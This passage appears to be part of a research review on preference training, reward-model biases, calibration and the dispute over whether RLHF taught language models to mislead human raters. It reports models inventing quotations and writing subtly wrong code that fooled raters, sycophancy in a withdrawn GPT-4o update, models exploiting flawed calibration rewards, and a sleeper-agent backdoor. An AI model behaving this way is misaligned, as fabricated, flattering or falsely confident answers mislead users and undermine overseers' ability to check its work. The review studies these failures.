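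The conversation baseline accounts for differences between people and between prompts, and the model effect accounts for how much people liked each model overall. Each weight then measures how ratings vary with one feature, such as length, among answers to the same prompt, with the other features held constant.

Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. The corresponding figures were 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 2.14 points, and words of caution made almost no difference. Later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the weight of length was only 1.84 points.

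These effects are modest. The median gap between the highest- and lowest-rated answers in a conversation was 52 points. Model identity and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve measured features raised that to 25.6%.

The study also didn't measure accuracy. Its stand-in for "factual and informative" was the number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words, which wrong dates would raise as much as correct ones. The results show that participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, but they can't show that raters prefer length to truth. Participants may often have been right, because half the answers in the dataset had 57 words or fewer, and an extra sentence could easily add something useful. The result might differ for answers of several hundred words, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred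 longer texts only until they became repetitive.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who said that a quality mattered to them rewarded it more than others did. They let each weight depend on the person:

personal weight = common weight + γ × stated importance

If stated priorities guide ratings, γ should be positive. When the researchers measured the seven qualities by features of the text, the average γ was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. When they measured them by other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, the average was 0.93. As a check, they matched each priority with the model's reputation for a different quality, and the average fell to about zero.

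People tend to reward the qualities they say they want, as far as they and other raters can perceive them. Other people's perception may be a reasonable standard for safety or creativity, but it is not one for factual accuracy, because people can consider a model factual without ever having checked its facts.

Part of the preference for length is a matter of taste. Participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The researchers detected at least one request for a longer answer from 24% of participants, compared with 7% for a shorter answer, though their method missed most requests of both kinds. Developers who removed this preference entirely would ignore something many users want.

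Participants' preferences differed in stable ways, especially over length, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate one person's weights well. Adding personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model improved them by 1.11 points. When participants compared two answers from the same model, the general weights predicted the preferred one only 54.8% of the time. Preferences also varied by subject, with length mattering more in conversations on controversial topics. Averaging across many raters removes most of these differences but preserves the shared preference for length.

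Public voting sites face the same difficulty when they rank models. LMArena, where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models, has an adjustment called style control. An adjustment of this kind adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(voter prefers A to B) = σ(a − b + w × [style of A − style of B])

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, σ is the curve defined earlier, and w is the weight that voters give to style. If the longer answer tends to win whichever model wrote it, w rises, and a model that wins mainly through length loses strength. The adjustment doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it also lowers the strength of a model whose answers are longer because they contain more information. It doesn't detect errors either, so a short, plain answer gains as much from it when confidently wrong as when correct.

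### Whether raters overlook errors or don't mind them

Most of these results fit the view that raters care about accuracy but often can't recognize it. Raters said accuracy mattered to them, and they rewarded what they perceived as quality. Their judgments also reflect correctness when the task allows it. In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, for instance, raters could judge, though imperfectly, whether the code worked.

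If the problem is that raters don't notice errors, drawing their attention to errors should help. Hosking and colleagues found some support for this. Raters who had searched for errors gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely than the scores of raters who had not searched. The researchers saw this as a priming effect. But the searchers' scores were compared with their own error marks, while the other raters' scores were compared with marks made by other people. A searcher who disliked a text from the start might both mark more errors and give a lower score, which would produce the same pattern without any improvement in judgment.

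Developers could also give raters tools for checking facts. In McVerry's account, Liao and Sundar found that offering people a way to verify a chatbot's claims made them more sceptical. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but many still relied on the chatbot when they could have checked it. Some participants verified every answer and others never did, and this depended more on the person than on the chatbot. A developer who gives all raters the same tools may therefore still get checked judgments from some and first impressions from others.

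## How reward models and training change confidence and style

A reward model is trained on raters' choices, so it should learn whatever weight they give to length or a confident tone. It may also give these features more weight than the raters did. For example, if the answers raters chose for other reasons also tend to contain technical terms, a reward model can predict many of those choices from the terms alone. Ordinary preference data mixes these features, so to separate them researchers build pairs of answers that differ in one feature and as little else as possible.

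### Where reward models depart from raters

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Rewriting also changes an answer in other ways, so the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. People judged 100 pairs per feature, with three judgments per pair and the majority deciding.

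Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, so reversing every choice would have brought them closer to people. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. The reward models could therefore have learned their preference for lists directly from raters, but their preference for jargon and vagueness was much stronger than that of these human judges.

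The researchers also had three commercial language models judge which answer was better. These AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This matters because AI raters now supply much of the preference data. The reward models chose sycophantic answers at roughly the same rate as people, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of those pairs.

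The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Across the test pairs for all five features, a feature's presence correlated on average +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Training seems to have amplified a slight preference in the data into a clear one in the reward models. But this evidence is correlational, and reward models may also inherit preferences from the language models they started as.

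To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, exaggerated that feature in the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the modified pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had been no more biased than people on those two features, so the correction made them favor those features too little.

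### Biases that persist in newer reward models

Human choices are a weak standard when people may be wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) instead used questions with known answers to test five public reward models, including the top model on a leading benchmark. For school maths problems, they paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of either 171 or 477 words.

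An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose correctly when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected. Long answers therefore don't always have an advantage in current preference training.

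The results for expressions of doubt were more uniform. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A reward model that can tell right from wrong should produce this order:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

All five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%. Training on these scores can therefore reward a model for dropping its qualifications, whether or not it is right.

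Reward models also overrated answers that agreed with the user. When a user's message suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, even though the test included only questions they got right without the suggestion.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases without retraining. For hedging, they averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and subtracted that component from the activations for every answer. This method reduced the biases for length and hedging, and average benchmark accuracy stayed within about a point of its original 70.1%. It didn't work for sycophancy, because any reduction in agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

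Correcting for length bias raised average accuracy only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 answers to new maths problems. A bias that is easy to detect in paired answers can still have little effect on accuracy when the candidates vary in many other ways.

### Higher scores for stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, separated confidence from content by adding a stated confidence score out of ten to two identical copies of an answer. One copy received a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. They did this both for answers that a standard benchmark labels as better and for those it labels as worse.

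The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score for every kind of answer. A model trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward, did the same. Since the rest of the text was identical, neither length nor extra information can explain the result. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably generalised from a broader preference for assured wording. That would fit Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

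### Measuring calibration

To find out whether training on such rewards makes a model overconfident, researchers compare its confidence with how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

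ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It states 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 22 right, which is 55%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

A model can have a low ECE and still state confidence that isn't useful. If the same model stated 67% confidence on every question, its ECE would be zero, because 67% of its answers were right, but a user could no longer tell which answers to double-check. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

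ECE also falls when an overconfident model becomes more accurate. A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.40 at 50% accuracy and 0.20 at 70% accuracy, although it still states 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

Researchers can calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its next words, or prompt the model to state it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that one measure can be well calibrated when the other is not. Users normally see only the text, including any hedging, so the internal probabilities are an imperfect guide to how confident an answer sounds.

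### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave early evidence that RLHF can damage calibration. Few developers have published calibration results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine later releases or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

Outside researchers can still measure how post-training changes open-weight models when developers publish the versions from before and after it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of versions from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points after post-training, while average expected calibration error (ECE), calculated from the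 models' probabilities for the answer options, rose from 0.06 to 0.22. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model.

Part of the increase came from the chat format. Without it, the post-trained models had an average ECE of 0.19. The same researchers found that models expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the confidence measure. Putting the answer in the user's message reduced overconfidence without retraining.

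These comparisons cover all of post-training, not preference training alone. Leng and colleagues came closer to isolating preference training because they measured the same models immediately before and after it. They concluded that it generally worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered without first writing out its reasoning, the ECE of its stated confidence fell on four of six test sets, probably in part because the model was more accurate on those four.

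The damage was clearer when the model stated its confidence during training, because the reward model's bias favoured such statements. In another version of the experiment, Leng and colleagues asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and left the reward model unchanged. ECE rose on five of the six test sets compared with the starting model. On MMLU's four professional subjects, which include law and medicine, it rose from 0.43 to 0.50 even though accuracy increased slightly, from 48% to 50%.

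Rewarding bad behaviour doesn't always damage calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident words. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training was short, and the starting model had often resisted the planted errors. Sahoo also calculated confidence from the model's answer probabilities, so its wording may have changed more than this measure shows. Still, this experiment and the null result from Lamparth and colleagues' small Llama model are evidence that a flawed reward doesn't automatically cause overconfidence.

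### Overconfidence without raters

Models can become miscalibrated even when trained only on automatic checks of correctness, so raters' taste for confidence is not the whole explanation. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward only for correct answers. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence, calculated from its word probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98.

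Their explanation is that the reward depends only on how much probability the model gives to correct solutions. Putting all the probability on one correct solution earns the maximum, so nothing in the reward stops the model from becoming nearly certain. This certainty can then carry over to similar problems where the solution is wrong. They conclude from their proof that every optimum puts all the probability on one correct solution, which is too strong. Spreading it over several correct solutions earns the same reward, so correctness rewards allow the model to become nearly certain of one solution but don't require it.

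Across the five maths benchmarks, overall ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.25 because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. But when Ma and colleagues isolated overconfidence by counting only bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, the error rose from 0.31 to 0.36. When they asked the model to state its confidence instead, this overconfidence error fell from 0.43 to 0.36. AUROC for stated confidence also fell, from 0.61 to 0.53, which is barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

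*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why models may bluff. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance scores. Developers who optimise models for such tests therefore encourage guessing, even if no rater prefers a confident tone.

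A penalty for errors would change this. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is three points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. They also note that RLHF and DPO can reduce some false statements, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so preference training may partly counteract the errors they describe.

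### What preference training adds

A correctness reward gives a wrong answer the same score however confident it sounds, as in the earlier example with a perfect test suite. If a reward model scores assured wording higher, training on it makes the more confident version of the same mistake more likely.

Fein and colleagues' tests suggest that preference training can also reward a confident error more than a hedged correct answer, which an accurate check of correctness never does. The distinctive risk of preference training is therefore that it can directly reward a model for sounding sure when it is wrong. Correctness rewards favor guessing over abstaining and fail to discourage overconfidence, but they give no bonus for confident wording.

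The training results are consistent with this distinction. Overconfidence in stated scores fell when Ma and colleagues trained with correctness rewards, while the ECE of stated scores rose when Leng and colleagues applied preference rewards to those scores. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two groups used different models, training questions and tests. A proper test would train copies of one model with each kind of reward and compare how confident they sounded on the questions they got wrong.

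### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

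Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of ordinary users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that specifically tracked sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call". It had already acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

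The OpenAI episode is evidence from a deployed system that optimising for approval can make a model worse, but the approval came from users, not paid raters. A user who clicks thumbs-up is rating an answer in their own conversation, perhaps about their own plans or beliefs. A paid rater usually compares answers to another person's question and follows written instructions, so flattery may have less appeal. OpenAI did not say whether its primary reward signal came from paid raters, so the episode cannot show that paid raters' feedback is safer.

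OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not report how the model would have behaved without the new feedback reward. The episode concerned flattery and agreement, and OpenAI did not report whether the update made factual answers less accurate.

### Rewards that include calibration

Developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. The best-known method, RLCR, comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and an automatic check sets z to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is:

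R = z − (c − z)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence c equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36 and stating 0.9 gives 0.27. Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every calibration reward has both properties. If developers remove the first z and reward calibration alone, the honest model earns −0.24, while a model that gives an obviously wrong answer and states zero confidence earns 0. Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic one can create the same incentive even when the reward for correctness remains. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards avoid this problem.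 It also reports that models trained with vulnerable rewards exploited them on some questions in practical datasets.

Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method, DCPO, in which the correctness reward adjusts only the words of the solution and the calibration reward adjusts only the confidence score that follows. The maths figures below are averages over five benchmarks, using stated confidence, and the coding figures come from version 5 of LiveCodeBench.

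| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Coding accuracy | Coding ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 46.4% | 0.435 | 22.8% | 0.482 |
| Correctness reward only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 32.0% | 0.393 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 26.7% | 0.231 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 31.4% | 0.223 |

Both methods greatly reduced calibration error. RLCR lowered coding accuracy by about five points, while DCPO barely lowered it. DCPO's apparent gain in maths accuracy is less certain, because the model trained only on correctness scored 60.4% when the researchers calculated confidence from its word probabilities instead of asking it for a score.

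A model's ECE can fall without its confidence scores getting better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models stated confidence below 0.5 on fewer than 5% of answers before calibration training. Reinforcement learning can only reward scores that the model produces, so it rarely reinforced low ones. RLCR reduced ECE in their experiment but did not improve AUROC. Between an easier maths benchmark and a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%.

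Their remedy is to teach the model a wider range of scores first. They sample 50 answers to each question and score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's target confidence is the average of that score and the share of the 50 that were correct. If 20 of the 50 are correct, a correct answer has a target of 0.7 and a wrong one a target of 0.2. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples at each target. Across 16 benchmarks and five calibration methods, this first step improved calibration and better separated right answers from wrong ones, with similar accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead reads confidence directly from the model, because written scores tend to collapse to a handful of values.

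All these methods need a reliable way to check answers during training. Exam questions in law and medicine have answer keys, but open-ended advice usually doesn't. Leng and colleagues' methods avoid the need for a key. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on the answer that the preference data marks as better and low confidence on the other. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

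adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average reward) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer without its confidence statement. High confidence earns a bonus when the answer scores above the recent average and a penalty when it scores below. Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.50 on the professional subjects of MMLU after training with the unchanged reward model. The first method reduced the ECE to 0.38, with accuracy of about 50%, and the second reduced it to 0.33, with accuracy of about 48%.

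Even the better result leaves a large gap between confidence and accuracy. These methods also treat whatever raters or the reward model prefer as correct. In the enoxaparin example, three in four raters chose the dangerous dose, so these methods would reward the model for stating high confidence in that dose and low confidence in the right one.

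## The experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing, and the dispute over it

A model can mislead people without stating any confidence, for instance by arguing well for a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether preference training has this effect. They asked people to judge a model's answers to reading and programming questions before and after training. After training, the model was right about as often, but people accepted far more of its wrong answers. Another team later found that the training code had left out most of the text that the reading questions were about. This seriously weakens the reading results, but the programming results have held up better.

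### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Groups of three to five people had determined the correct answers without a time limit. The researchers kept two of the four options for each question, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems, and a Python program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem.

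Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 learned the reading format from 531 example answers, and DeepSeek-Coder learned from 2,148 sample programs. The researchers then trained both with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

They ran the reading experiment twice, once with a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about such passages, and once with a general reward model trained on 38,716 pairwise preferences from Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LMArena.

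For programming, the researchers lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they used the two-test proxy described earlier, choosing the tests that the starting model's programs passed most often. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming experiment trained a model on an automatic check rather than on raters' preferences.

### How people judged the answers

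The 35 readers came from the freelance site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The 10 programmers were mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who cheated, were careless or agreed with the model too readily during practice.

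Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups rated how likely the answer was to be correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and only a rating above 50% counted as approval. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. These raters therefore had a clearer reason to look for errors than someone who only has to pick the better of two answers.

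Each comparison covered 250 questions. On 200 of them, the two versions of the model were either both right or both wrong, in roughly equal numbers, so each false positive rate below rests on about 100 questions. The reading questions make an especially clean comparison because they have only two options, so when both versions are wrong, they give the same answer and can differ only in how they argue for it.

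| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three comparisons. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The scoring may have contributed, because a rater who chose "unsure" was counted as rejecting the answer, and so as wrong whenever the answer was correct. But the scoring cannot explain the rise in false positives, since an unsure rater was never counted as accepting a wrong answer.

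Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters had produced the result. Between 71% and 76% of readers made more errors after the model's training, as did nine of the ten programmers. With the rater as the unit of analysis, the p-values were 0.003 for both reading comparisons and 0.049 for programming, which only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

Raters did not try less hard when judging the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Readers accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained. Programmers more often chose 75%, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

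### Why the wrong answers were more convincing

On the reading questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. On a question about the effects of moving funds to open-access journals, the starting model argued loosely for the wrong option. The trained model defended the same option with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the rater gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. In other cases, the trained model picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option.

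The starting model's errors were also easier to notice. Its arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, whereas the trained model's arguments consistently supported its choice. When the trained model's arguments confused cause and effect, the mistake was harder to spot.

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but the rater caught only the starting model's error. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so raters tended to give up reading the code and rely on their tests. These programs also had fewer of the constructions that programmers check first, such as a list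 index that might go past the end of the list.

Some of these changes, such as arguing consistently and avoiding index errors, are improvements in themselves, but they also remove clues that a wrong answer is wrong. This matches the worked example, in which training polished correct and incorrect answers alike. Inventing quotations, however, has no benefit when the answer is right.

The reading format may also have made raters more trusting from the start, because both versions of the model argued for a single answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people accepted more AI answers when they saw an explanation or the model's reasoning. When the explanation gave only the case for the answer, a much larger share of the accepted answers were wrong. That share was lowest when people saw the case for and against. The format stayed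 the same throughout, so it can't explain the change after training, but it may help explain why raters already accepted more than 40% of wrong answers beforehand.

Wen and colleagues also tested a method that might catch flaws people miss by looking for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance on the programs in this experiment, although it was nearly perfect (AUROC 0.993) at spotting flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger.

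### Training on correctness instead

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers repeated the training with perfect ones. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters judged answers to 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than under the flawed rewards.

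The raters' confidence changed too. On reading questions, they often chose "unsure", because training did not reward the model for improving its explanations. On programming problems, they became more confident and better calibrated. This control shows that whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers much more convincing depends on what it rewards.

However, rewarding correctness does not guarantee answers that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths, rewarding only correct answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution reliably judged those written before training, but they were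 slower and less accurate with those written after it, particularly on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

The two results are compatible. Raters in the maths experiment struggled because the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues reported the raters' overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether they accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more right ones. The raters also had 45 seconds, compared with three or ten minutes in the other experiment.

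As a remedy, the OpenAI team rewarded solutions that were both correct and convincing to a much smaller model, which they kept retraining to resist tricks. Contractors could judge these solutions about as well as the starting model's. The solutions were far more accurate than the starting model's, but less accurate than solutions from a model trained on correctness alone.

### What the training code left out

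Wen and colleagues presented their study at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. That December, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) posted a critique on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and a version later appeared among the blog posts of ICLR 2026. The three had set out to extend the experiment to AI feedback, and at first they reproduced the training result on reading questions, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

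Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The starting model supplied with the original code was already lopsided, answering B to 88.5% of questions. When they looked for the cause, they found two problems:

- The code cut every story to 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000 and Llama 2 can take 4,096. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.
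- Neither reward model saw the story at all during reinforcement learning. Each received the question, the two options and the model's argument. The task-specific reward model had not seen the stories during its own training either.

On most questions, then, the language model could not determine the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, so higher reward had to come mainly from arguments that sounded better. This also changes how to interpret the finding that correctness barely moved. The reading model was right about 52% of the time before training and about 50% afterwards, which is about what guessing would achieve on questions with two options.

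Chandna and colleagues fixed the experiment for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take much longer inputs. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reward and accuracy then rose together, with accuracy increasing from 49% to 72%.

They also ran a version with the new model and instructions but kept the old problems, cutting the stories short and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as training continued. The researchers define the original failure as reward rising while accuracy falls, and they claim that the missing information is entirely responsible for it. Their own test contradicts this, because the failure did not return when they took the information away again. The newer model or the changed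 instructions must explain part of the difference, though full access to the story clearly explains the large gain in accuracy.

Their definition is also narrower than the original claim. A model can become better at misleading people without becoming less accurate if it keeps guessing while its arguments become more persuasive. The version with missing information may have done this. Only human raters could have settled the question, and Chandna and colleagues did not recruit any.

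For the same reason, the rise to 72% doesn't show that the remaining errors were easy to spot. Suppose the false positive rate in the repaired experiment rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original. In every 100 answers, raters would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones afterwards. They would be misled less often overall, although each wrong answer would be more likely to mislead them. The false positive rate after training would have to exceed 85% for raters to accept more wrong answers than before.

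The critics did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward. They had a tight academic budget, and each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They reasonably infer that the task-specific version must have the same flaw, because its reward model never saw the stories.

The critics tested the programming experiment even less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens and limited the model's programs to the same length. A model might learn to write dense programs to fit, which would make its errors harder to find. However, the critics did not retrain the model without the limits, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect.

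The control model, trained with perfect rewards, supports their doubt. Raters became better calibrated on its programs, even though it probably had the same length limits. If so, those limits alone did not make programs deceptive.

### How well the reply answers the critique

Wen's team replied in a statement that accompanied the LessWrong post. They mainly argued that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real conditions, since people with limited time can't check a long source. There is some truth in this, because reading one of these passages at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, and the raters in the experiment had three minutes.

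But a hurried reader can still search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do because it was not given the passage. The team pointed to earlier studies in which judges also lacked the full text. As Chandna and colleagues note, the judges in those studies had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Inventing a quotation therefore carried a risk that was absent from this experiment. The nearest professional equivalent would be a lawyer who rates a summary of a contract without receiving the contract. That may happen, but it is an extreme case of limited information.

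The team also said that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that only the largest laboratories can afford to train on long texts. Shortening inputs may be standard practice, but it is not standard to remove the information needed to answer nearly nine questions in ten. The critics' own computing bill suggests that cost is a real constraint. Still, 482 tokens is less than an eighth of what Llama 2 could take, and developers who can't afford long passages could ask questions about short ones.

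Their strongest point is that they never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such. In that sense, the sophistry was unintended, as they named it. In their reply, they called the experiment a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. That fairly describes the reading experiment, but in the original study they contrasted their work with experiments that used "non-standard engineering practices" and said that the behaviour emerged from a standard pipeline.

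Chandna and colleagues overstate one criticism. They write that the study never mentions the missing information, but a table in the study's appendix lists each model's inputs and leaves the story out of the reward model's. Few readers would have taken this as a warning, because the omission looks like shorthand. The table also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, although the code supplied part of it. The table does not mention the 482-token limit.

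### What the dispute leaves standing

The critique concerns how the models were trained, not the human measurements, which still show that raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The reading experiment therefore shows that when a reward carries almost no information about correctness, training can improve a model's arguments enough that people believe its wrong answers more often. In the notation of the theory section, this is the case where c is close to zero. Expert fields may have many questions of this kind, but the experiment can't show how many.

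The claim that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers to reading questions more convincing by default does not hold up. The size of the effect on those questions is also not a reliable guide to other systems. In the repaired experiment, where the language model and the reward model could both see the source, a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences made the language model considerably more accurate. This is evidence against the idea that such preferences are too superficial to reward correct answers.

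The programming result is better supported, because its reward depended partly on correctness and the raters could run the code. Other work also makes it plausible. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that contractors struggled to tell passing programs from failing ones when researchers sampled many attempts at hard problems, and that AI-written critiques did little to help. But the programming result depends on ten students, one small model and a reward that used only two tests.

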